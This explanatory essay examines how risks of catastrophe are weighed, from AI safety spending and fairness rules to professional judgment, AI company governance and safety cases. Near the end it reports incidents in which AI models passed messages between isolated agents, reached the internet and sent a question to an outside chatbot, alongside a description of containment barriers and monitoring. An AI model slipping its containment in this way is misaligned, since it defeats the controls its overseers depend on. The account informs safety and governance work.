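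### Jones on how much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, took the development of AI as given and asked what share of its income society should spend on making AI safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

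A quick calculation supports the same conclusion. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 6 percent of GDP a year. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

Jones's model drops that assumption. Extinction has a 1 percent chance at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. If society spends *G* years' GDP in total, the remaining risk in percent is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*G*. The central case gives no weight to future generations. Jones reports that society should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 percent. The figure falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the initial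 risk is 0.5 percent, and rises to 29.5 percent if society values one future generation as large as the present one. Across 10 million random combinations of the inputs, the average was 8.1 percent, and the best amount was zero in a third of them.

However, the central result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person and lowers each person's chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. That is about $40 million per death avoided, four times the $10 million that Jones starts from. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to mix its units. It measures the value of a life in years of consumption, but its equation for the best amount includes the cost of only one of the ten years of spending. With all ten years counted, the best amount in the central case is zero, and the extinction risk would have to be 10 percent instead of 1 percent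 to justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP. The average across the random combinations is also too high because they use the same equation.

Society may still be spending too little. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the corrected equation gives spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year. The first few billion dollars of safety research might also achieve far more per dollar than the model assumes. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of people in the distant future.

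### Estimating the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Jones assumes a probability of catastrophe and calculates what follows from it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating such probabilities with Bayesian networks, which break one large unknown into smaller ones that experts can estimate separately. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of a fraudulent email, with a few possible states. Arrows show which variables influence which others, and every node has a table of the probabilities of its states, given the states of the nodes that influence it.

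Their illustration is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to click on a link or reveal a password. They cite an experiment in which a largely automated AI system persuaded 54 percent of its targets to click, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing messages. A very small network can combine those two rates with some invented ones. Suppose half of all phishing emails are convincing and half are crude, and a company's filter lets through 20 percent of the convincing ones and 10 percent of the crude ones. The chance that an email gets through and someone clicks is

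0.5 × 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.06

or 6 percent. If AI tools spread and 90 percent of the emails become convincing, the chance rises to 9.8 percent. If the company then improves its filter so that only 10 percent of the convincing emails get through, it falls to 5 percent. An analyst can also reason backwards. In the original case, if someone has clicked, there is a 90 percent chance that the email was a convincing one. When new evidence arrives, such as a test of a new AI model, the analyst changes the table it bears on and recalculates the rest.

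Jackson and colleagues prefer this kind of network to the alternatives because it can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and does not need a long record of past catastrophes. Ecologists and maritime safety researchers already use such networks where data are scarce. Cyberattacks are also common enough to provide some of the data, which is less true of other dangers from AI.

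The paper proposes a method but does not yet estimate the overall risk, and the only network it contains is an illustrative one for phishing. Its authors acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn a model's test score into a probability of real harm. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products, and that nobody has data to validate a network for catastrophes that have not happened. They cite Barrett and colleagues (2025), who built quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks and had to simplify heavily, for instance by assuming that each step of an attack either succeeds or fails.

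Even a good network would supply only part of an analysis. A developer that learned that its model would raise the success rate of phishing from 6 to 9.8 percent would still have to compare releasing the model with restricting access, delaying the release, or helping companies improve their filters first. Jackson and colleagues similarly describe defining intolerable risk as a problem for society that statistics cannot solve.

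### Losses with no upper limit

When the worst outcomes are bad enough, the expected loss can depend on where the analyst stops counting. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a loss of 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, and so on, with each loss ten times larger and ten times less likely than the one before. Each step adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total is 5 if the analyst stops at a loss of a million, 11 if the analyst stops at a trillion, and infinite if there is no stopping point.

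Martin Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem in a paper on the economics of climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so the probability of extreme warming shrinks only slowly as the warming gets worse. Statisticians call this a fat tail. In Weitzman's standard utility functions, the harm from losing another dollar grows without limit as people approach having nothing. Together, these assumptions imply that society should be willing to give up almost everything today for a little more security in the future. A cost-benefit analysis can then give a finite answer only if the analyst cuts off the worst cases, and the answer depends on where the cutoff is.

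William Nordhaus (2011) replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People do not behave as though the harm were unlimited, since they accept tiny chances of death for ordinary conveniences. Robert Pindyck (2011) showed that if the value of an extra dollar has a ceiling, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

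A finite ceiling on the cost of human extinction seems reasonable as long as the analysis counts only people now alive. Valuing each of roughly 340 million Americans at $14.2 million gives a total of about $4.8 quadrillion, so removing a one in a million chance of losing them all would be worth about $4.8 billion. Jones also gives extinction a finite cost, by setting the utility of being dead at zero.

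The result then depends heavily on the ceiling, which was Weitzman's main worry. If the catastrophe in the launch example costs 100,000 instead of 10,000, launching now is best only if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.02 percent, rather than 0.20 percent. Analysts who count all the people who might ever live would set the cost higher still, and nothing in the example justifies stopping at a particular figure. Analysts can at least publish the results for several ceilings, so that readers can see whether the choice of option depends on the ceiling.

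### What analysts leave out

An analysis can rank only the options it includes. In Jones's simple model of growth, a society that stops using AI stays at today's level of consumption forever. Tom Houlden (2024), in a summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma*, added economic growth from other sources. This weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because part of the wealth would come without AI. Houlden also added the option of pausing AI to work on safety. In his later paper on spending, Jones assumes that AI goes ahead, which rules out the option of not building it.

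Formal analyses can also omit consequences. A commenter on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Jones omits the main arguments against extinction and therefore greatly overvalues options that risk it. Defenders of formal analysis can reply that critics can add what they think is missing, as Houlden did with growth and Jones did with future generations. This reply works less well for consequences that nobody has thought of, or that people recognise but cannot quantify, such as the loss of human control over important decisions.

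The benefits of AI are also hard to measure, which can distort an analysis in the opposite direction. A company can count its sales, but it cannot easily measure the value of curing a disease ten years earlier or of giving free advice to someone who could not afford a lawyer. If the true benefit in the launch example were 300 instead of 100, the break-even risk compared with never launching would rise from 0.99 to 2.9 percent. Leaving out whatever is hard to measure therefore biases an analysis towards caution if the missing items are mostly benefits, and towards haste if they are mostly harms.

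### Invented precision and interested analysts

Jones describes the extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent per year in the growth model as "completely made up". He uses them to show how the choice depends on the risk, and they do that well, but the resulting 33 percent can mislead if quoted without that explanation. Drawing the risk at random does not remove the problem, because someone still has to choose the range. When Jones let the extinction risk go up to 10 percent instead of 2, the average recommended spending rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP.

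People who refuse to put a number on a catastrophe still make a judgment about it, however. A company that launches at once in the three-option example is acting as though the risk were below 0.20 percent, even if nobody there has written that down. An explicit number gives other people something to dispute. For example, anyone can find the apparent mistake in the spending model by multiplying a few published figures. If an expert had simply recommended spending 15.8 percent of GDP, the recommendation would have been much harder to check.

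Openness protects less well when the analyst wants a particular answer. A company that hopes to launch at a risk of 0.5 percent can publish a correct calculation showing that launching is worth 49.5 and never launching is worth zero, and leave out the option of waiting, which is worth 64.8. An opponent could just as easily make launching look reckless by assigning a larger loss to a catastrophe. The usual remedy is to have someone with different interests repeat the analysis, but that person needs the company's data and enough money and skill to do the work.

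## Risks that fall on people who do not get the benefits

A cost-benefit total can be positive even when the people who bear the risk get nothing in return. Suppose a new landfill for hazardous waste would save each of a million people $100, but would expose each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from the waste. The benefits come to $100 million. The analyst expects one death and values it at $10 million, so the landfill has a net benefit of $90 million. Yet each neighbour bears a loss worth $10,000 and gets none of the savings.

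### The potential Pareto test

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The landfill fails that test, but it passes the weaker one behind cost-benefit totals, the potential Pareto test. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If each of the million people paid $20, every neighbour would receive $20,000, twice the loss, and everyone else would still be $80 better off. The test does not require anyone to pay, and the net benefit is $90 million whether or not they do.

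One defence of the test is that if a society approves every project with a positive total, gains and losses even out, because the people who lose from a landfill may gain from a new road or power station. But losses accumulate if the same poor district gets the landfill, the incinerator and the motorway. Fischhoff doubted that losers would win often enough to overlook an apparent injustice, and thought they might want compensation every time. He wrote that even someone mildly cynical about how society distributes its wealth could fear routinely coming off worst, and he cited two works on race and toxic waste in the United States.

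Executive Order 12,291 required US agencies to weigh the total costs and benefits of major regulations, regardless of who received them. The 1987 court ruling on pollution standards, by contrast, barred the Environmental Protection Agency from considering the cost of compliance when it set an acceptable level of risk, so the agency had to ignore the benefits of cheaper operation. Fischhoff wanted a rule that considered benefits and also protected individuals.

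### Fischhoff's test for every member of society

Fischhoff's 1994 criterion requires a technology's benefits to outweigh its risks for every member of society. This rules out a landfill if the neighbours get nothing, but could allow it if each of them gets $20,000. Benefits other than money also count, such as peace of mind or a reduction in another risk.

This approach keeps the central idea of the options argument, which is to judge a risk together with whatever comes with it. A fixed limit on individual risk would also protect the neighbours, but it does not distinguish between a worker who chose a cheap house by the plant gate and a child whose parents could not afford to move away.

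The criterion works better as a condition that options should meet before the regulator compares them than as a way to pick the best one. Two landfill designs might both pass, and if none passes, the region still has to put its waste somewhere. The criterion also gives the operator a reason to look for new options, since a failing design can pass if the operator lowers the risk or shares more of the benefit.

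Nobody could ask every citizen about every technology, so Fischhoff proposed that a sample of citizens help set general rules about which trade-offs are acceptable. They would have time to deliberate, as a jury does. Agency staff would then estimate each technology's risks and benefits and apply the rules in three stages.

1. *Screening.* The agency sets aside people whose risk is so small that they would want nothing in return for it. For the landfill, that might be everyone living more than 50 miles away.
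2. *Balancing.* It checks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for each remaining person, perhaps starting with those who face the most risk or get the least benefit. It can treat people in similar situations as a group.
3. *Adjusting.* It applies exceptions written in advance. For example, it might require higher compensation in poor communities, so that a company gains less by choosing a site where people will settle for little. It might also require further safety measures that are cheap enough, even after a technology has passed.

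Fischhoff allowed several compromises to make this workable. A neighbour who knew that one refusal could stop the landfill might demand nearly all of its $90 million net benefit. The agency would therefore use the compensation that people would ordinarily consider fair if they had no veto to exploit and nobody was coercing them. Fischhoff compared this to a government that takes land for a road and pays the owner the market value.

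The technology would also have to be acceptable only to people with reasonable attitudes to risk. That might exclude someone who risks malnutrition to avoid traces of pesticide, or someone who routinely ignores free ways of staying safe. The law might also exclude some concerns, such as dread of a technology. The agency could therefore record the landfill as acceptable to everyone even though a neighbour with an unusual but sincere fear considers herself worse off.

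The result would still be open to challenge. The sponsor of a technology that failed the test would have to improve the trade-off or show why it deserved an exception, and opponents of one that passed would have to explain why it should meet a stricter test.

### Hansson's objection to adding people together

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected to any method that lets a benefit for one person cancel a risk to another. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who would have a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means ten, so a rule that minimises expected deaths would require sending him. Hansson argued that a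 rational person could refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

Refusing to send in the repairman would lead to about nine more deaths on average, which many people would find too many. Hansson's entry on risk in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes a case where the expected deaths are closer, because the alternative is to expose 100 people to a 1 percent chance of death each. Sparing the one person in that case adds only 0.1 expected deaths. Someone could spare that person but still send in the repairman in the first case, so the examples support giving fairness some weight but don't settle how much.

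The best argument for judging risks by total expected harm comes from repeated decisions. If a region expects 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, the requirement will reliably save about 100 people a year. Hansson accepted this argument for large numbers of similar events, but not for rare ones, where chance does not average out. No number of other good decisions could make up for a nuclear war. Even when total deaths reliably fall, the people who run the risk may not share in the benefit.

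Medicine already uses a stricter standard. Hansson's *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004) explains that conventional risk analysis compares the total benefits to everyone with the total risks, whereas the ethical review of clinical trials compares them for each participant. Risk analysis would accept the landfill, but the clinical-trial standard would not. Hansson thought the difference came from tradition and social relations, since nobody seemed to have chosen it by comparing the reasons for each approach. Parodi's *Introduction* to the same journal issue traces the medical standard to a reaction against abuses, and mentions the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, which involved 400 uninformed men over 40 years.

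### A reason that the exposed person could share

Hansson started from the premise that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that sufficiently strong reasons can override it. He then sought a rule for deciding when reasons are strong enough.

A rule that each risk must bring the person exposed to it a greater benefit would stop all traffic, because a stranger's drive through Stockholm endangers pedestrians who gain nothing from it. The rule could instead allow an exchange, in which everyone may drive and everyone accepts the danger from other drivers. But people also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never uses, while a factory whose product she does use endangers somebody else. The rule therefore has to apply to the whole system of risks and benefits.

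A system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagined a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while the other lives in safety and comfort. Under his final rule, one person may put another at risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that also benefits the person at risk.

In ordinary risk analysis, a regulator only has to show that a landfill's benefits exceed its risks. Under Hansson's rule, the regulator has to justify exposing a particular neighbour, whom Hansson calls Ms. Smith. The $100 million that other people will save gives her no reason to agree. She might accept the risk in return for $20,000, or because other districts have taken the incinerator and the power station that she relies on.

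### Whether everyone gets a veto

If everyone had to agree to every risk, hardly anyone could do anything. Hansson himself called this "a society of stalemates", in which one resident could forbid another to drive, and the other could forbid the first to heat a house with coal.

One reply is that very small risks do not violate anyone's rights. But the philosopher Robert Nozick noted that under traditional theories of rights, even stealing a penny is a violation, so these theories give no obvious reason to ignore a small probability of harm. Another reply is that people may infringe the right if they pay compensation. *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines both replies, finds serious practical problems with each, and concludes that the difficulty seems fatal to such a right unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

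Fischhoff avoids giving each exposed person a veto by relying on the values of reasonable people instead of actual consent. Hansson avoids it by judging the whole system, so a pedestrian cannot forbid one car journey if the traffic system treats her fairly. Under both approaches, someone other than the exposed person has to decide what is reasonable or equitable.

Asking what people would agree to in an imaginary fair situation does not settle this either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two accounts of how people would choose a society without knowing their place in it. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest expected utility. If money stands in for utility, people using Harsanyi's rule would accept the landfill without compensation, because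 a random person gains about $90 on average. People using a rule like Rawls's would reject it, because the neighbours are in the worst position and would be better off without it.

Hansson called his rule a preliminary proposal that needed more detail. Without a way to measure whether a system is equitable, a company could defend almost any risk by pointing to benefits its neighbours receive from other sources. Fischhoff's criterion is harder to evade because it applies to one technology at a time. But it may block a useful plant whose neighbours already get a fair return from other plants, unless the operator pays those neighbours.

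### Consent and compensation

Consent is easiest to obtain in medicine, where a doctor can explain an operation to one patient, who can refuse it. Consent is weaker evidence that people find a risk acceptable when their alternatives are poor. A family that stays beside the landfill because it cannot afford to move has not shown that it finds the risk acceptable. Under one of the rival criteria that van de Poel (2025) lists in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, a risk is unacceptable if the person imposing it has arbitrary power over which safe options the exposed person can choose from. By that criterion, the family could still object after receiving $20,000.

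Van de Poel argues that decision makers are often unsure which moral criterion is right, and that no formula for combining the criteria removes the doubt. He suggests adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, so that officials can explain a decision to the people it affects.

Compensation could go to everyone who runs a risk or only to those who are harmed. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts. About ten injuries are expected, and at least one is almost certain. One victim is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm.

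Endörfer uses contractualism, the theory that an action is wrong if individuals could reasonably reject every set of principles that allowed it. This theory permits air travel if we judge it by the risk each person faces beforehand, because a tiny risk to someone under the flight paths matters less than a traveller's loss of all flights. But it seems to forbid air travel if we judge it by the expected injuries, because someone will lose an arm, which is worse than giving up flying.

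Endörfer argues that judging a risk by each person's chance of harm beforehand cannot explain why Jeb, who lost an arm, should be compensated for his whole injury. If the loss of an arm warrants $1 million in compensation, a one in a million chance of losing it warrants $1. The airlines could pay $1 to each of the ten million people at risk, including Jeb, or $1 million to each of the ten victims. Both plans cost $10 million, but only the second compensates Jeb for the injury itself. Endörfer also thinks that judging risks by the injuries they are expected to cause would forbid less than critics assume, partly because compensation can make a risky activity easier to justify.

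Payment cannot fully compensate a person for their own death, either in advance or afterwards. If the landfill's operator pays each neighbour $20,000 in advance and one of them dies as a result of the landfill, that person has received $20,000 for their life. A payment after the death can go only to the family.

### People who cannot take part

People born after the decision cannot refuse a risk or negotiate a payment for it. In a footnote, Fischhoff suggested either counting the concern people today feel for later generations or calculating the consequences for future individuals directly. He expected that both costs and benefits would often become vanishingly small in the distant future. That is less plausible for a landfill that may leak for centuries after the people who saved money on it have died.

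Discounting can give such a risk almost no weight in the analysis. *Risk assessment* (Shrader-Frechette, 1998) cites discounting as a technique that can beg ethical questions about the rights of future generations. At 3 percent a year, a neighbour's $10,000 loss in 200 years has a present value of about $27. The usual defence is that $27 invested today would grow to $10,000 by then, but like the potential Pareto test, this defence relies on compensation that nobody has to provide.

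### AI risk without a say

Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic released their systems without asking for the public's consent. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Franzen (2026) reports both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, but worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people in a lab can use an estimate of 10 percent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, though almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane or a drug.

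The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people now alive have a great deal to gain from superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His models consider the interests of existing people and suggest that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In an online version of the paper, he adds that a full judgment would have to include other important factors.

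A surgical patient can usually refuse the operation. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom, then 58, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had more influence than almost anyone else over the race towards superintelligence, and therefore over Haggstrom's chances of living to 65.

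## Leaving the decision to professional judgment

Most safety decisions are made without a cost-benefit analyst. An engineer sizing a beam decides how strong it must be, and a doctor who sends a coughing patient home without an X-ray accepts some chance of missing pneumonia. Both are using professional judgment, which nobody can avoid entirely. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) pointed out in *Facts vs. Fears* that even when policymakers have plentiful statistics, someone eventually has to use judgment.

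### Codes, custom and fine-tuning

Engineers inherit much of their judgment from earlier engineers. After a series of boiler explosions in American factories, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued a boiler code in 1915. It required a safety factor of five, meaning the metal had to be five times as strong as the expected load demanded. As steel and inspection improved, the society's committees lowered the factor to four and then, in 1999, to 3.5.

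Doctors rely more on custom. US courts have traditionally asked whether a doctor did what competent colleagues would have done, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Supreme Court of Washington State rejected that defence. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 people of that age, and a 32-year-old patient had lost much of her sight to it. The court held that her doctors should have given her the simple, cheap test. At $10 a test, finding one case would cost $250,000. The profession's custom had implied that this was too much to spend, whether or not any doctor had calculated it.

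Licensing limits who may make these judgments. Only someone who has passed the profession's examinations may sign the drawings or prescribe the drug, and the licensing board can take the licence away.

Fischhoff and colleagues observed that, within these rules, professionals tend to pick one promising design and fine-tune it until it seems good enough. An engineer working on design K for the chemical plant might cut its expected deaths from 1 to 0.9 and never think of design M, which was cheaper and safer.

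Civil engineers who cannot test the ground thoroughly can use a more careful procedure, the observational method, which Ralph Peck set out in 1969. They design for the most likely conditions, list what could go wrong, prepare a remedy for each problem, and take measurements while they build. The method works only if the ground gives warning and the engineers can apply the remedy before the ground collapses.

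### The trade-off inside a safety factor

Suppose a committee is choosing the safety factor for an embankment above a village. A collapse would kill 100 people, and each 0.5 increase in the factor costs $8 million. The embankment's true strength follows a bell curve around the engineers' estimate, with a standard deviation of 15 percent.

| Safety factor | Chance of collapse | Expected deaths | Cost per death avoided, compared with the row above |
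|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.3 percent | 1.3 | |
| 2 | 0.043 percent | 0.043 | $6.3 million |
| 2.5 | 0.003 percent | 0.003 | $200 million |

A committee that chooses 2 acts as though avoiding a death were worth between $6.3 million and $200 million. Its members may never have discussed a price, and the engineers who later apply the code see only the number 2.

The implied price also depends on the size of the village. If a collapse would kill 1,000 people, stopping at 2 means refusing to pay $20 million per death avoided. If it would kill one person, requiring 2 instead of 1.5 means paying $630 million.

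Two embankments with the same safety factor can also differ in safety. If the clay is less familiar and the standard deviation is 25 percent, an embankment with a factor of 2 has a 2.3 percent chance of collapse, which is higher than the chance with a factor of 1.5 on the familiar clay. Errors of this size are realistic. Van and Barends write in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, a review of papers on ground engineering, that specialists are satisfied when calculations made after the event come within 10 to 50 percent of the measurements. An engineer who overestimated an embankment's strength by 50 percent would use up the entire margin in a safety factor of 1.5.

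### What experience corrects

The committee may still have chosen well. A safety factor gives some protection against bad workmanship and other errors that a formal analysis might omit. An engineer can apply it in an afternoon, and courts, insurers and licensing boards already enforce professional standards. Above all, a code can draw on experience with thousands of earlier structures, including those that collapsed.

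This trial and error is better at correcting safety factors that are too low than ones that are too high, because a collapse is obvious and wasted money attracts little attention. Learning from failures also requires failures that are common enough to study and small enough to survive.

An engineer does not learn from working with steel or clay how much a village should pay to avoid a death. That is a value judgment, and the villagers have at least as good a claim to make it as the engineer does. They may not know that anyone has made it, because an expert who says "in my professional judgment this is safe" gives them no reasoning to check. Professionals also tend to define a problem as the part of it they were trained to solve, so engineers asked to strengthen the embankment would probably not suggest moving the village.

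Professionals also work for clients. On the evening before the shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold. NASA objected, and a senior Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol withdrew its advice, NASA launched, and all seven people on board died. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

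### How well experts judge their own uncertainty

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration matters here because an expert who is too confident will choose too small a safety margin.

Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) tested engineers' judgment using an embankment that researchers deliberately loaded until its clay foundation failed. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which it would fail, and each gave a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the errors independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But the engineers all judged the same embankment from the same data, so one unexpected property of the clay could have misled them all. The result suggests that experts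 can be overconfident, but one embankment cannot show how overconfident they usually are.

In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), nine doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia for 1,531 patients with a cough, before seeing an X-ray. Of the patients they gave a nearly 90 percent chance of pneumonia, only about 20 percent had it. Some of that gap may reflect caution, because missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. If so, the doctors had mixed a value judgment into what looked like an estimate of fact.

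Weather forecasters do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977) examined thousands of rain forecasts in Chicago and found that the stated chances closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters give explicit probabilities every day and learn within hours whether it rained. Engineers who design embankments seldom get such quick feedback, since most embankments stand whether their safety margin was generous or barely enough.

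### Judging a technology without a record

Fischhoff and colleagues pointed out that there may be no one with proven competence to judge a new technology. A boiler inspector can point to decades of records showing which boilers exploded, but the first people to build a technology have no such record. They know more about the technology than anyone else, and it is easy to mistake this for knowing how dangerous it is.

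Forecasts of AI catastrophe show how much experts can disagree. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an excellent record on shorter-range questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with little effect.

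The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks of discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that, at the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent in the worried group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. If two advisers disagreed this much about the system in the earlier launch example, one would recommend launching it immediately and the other never launching it. A company that can choose its advisers can therefore get the recommendation it wants.

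Past accuracy does not yet show which group to believe. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found no clear link between accuracy and views on long-run risk. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and the specialists had put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

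Technical skill may not help much either. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This idea is central to many arguments that AI could be catastrophic, and experts who have never heard of it have not weighed it, however good they are at building models.

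Competence at smaller tasks is easier to prove. A security team that tries to break into an isolated computer system quickly learns whether it succeeded, and after hundreds of attempts it should be able to give calibrated estimates of its chance of success on the next one. No team can practise on catastrophes this way. Formal analysis has the same problem, because its probabilities of catastrophe come from the same experts, but it at least shows how much the choice depends on their numbers.

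### Who decides at AI companies

AI companies mostly rely on internal judgment, under rules they write themselves. Twelve companies had published such rules by 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews a model's abilities and safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend approving the model, testing it further or adding protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, leaders may reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2024 and 2025 versions, gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

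The standard these people apply is mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do. In cyber offence, for example, one sign of the middle tier is that a model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. Staff decide whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and may treat it as having reached the tier if they cannot rule that out. The company then records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning outdated, but its rules for accepting risk do not set a maximum probability.

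This arrangement has the main weaknesses of professional judgment and lacks some of its protections. Leaders who can overrule the safety group are also responsible for the company's revenue, much as Thiokol's managers had to keep NASA as a customer. An engineer who signs off an unsafe bridge can lose their licence, but AI developers need no licence to approve a model, and they have no safety code, based on decades of failures, that specifies how large a margin to leave.

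### What a safety case adds

In a safety case, a developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. If a company wants to train a model in isolation, the scope might be one training run on one set of computers. The objective might be to keep the model's chance of reaching the internet below 1 in 10,000. The argument would explain why each barrier should hold, and the evidence would include the results of attempts to break through them.

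In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company called full safety cases a goal and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

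OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, explains how the company controls risk from training to release. It splits the process into research, use by staff, and release to outsiders, and a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm alone. Staff then use the model with access to the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment. The company may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

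A written case is easier to criticize than a judgment given without reasons. OpenAI, for instance, contains a model with three barriers: a sandbox that restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine, and a block on the network. If each barrier in such a system has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single flaw defeats all three, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher. A critic who can see the calculation can ask about shared flaws. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models used one internal service, meant for fetching software components, both to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated and to reach the internet.

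The case can also set out how quickly staff would have to respond, which matters for the same reason as in Peck's method. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got a question out to an external chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes most of the delay after someone decides to stop, though a person may still need time to decide.

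Much of the judgment remains, because someone has to choose the 1 in 10,000 figure, decide whether the list of possible failures is complete, and say when the evidence is strong enough. Older industries have found that people can write a safety case without really asking these questions. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and had left many of the hazards unresolved.

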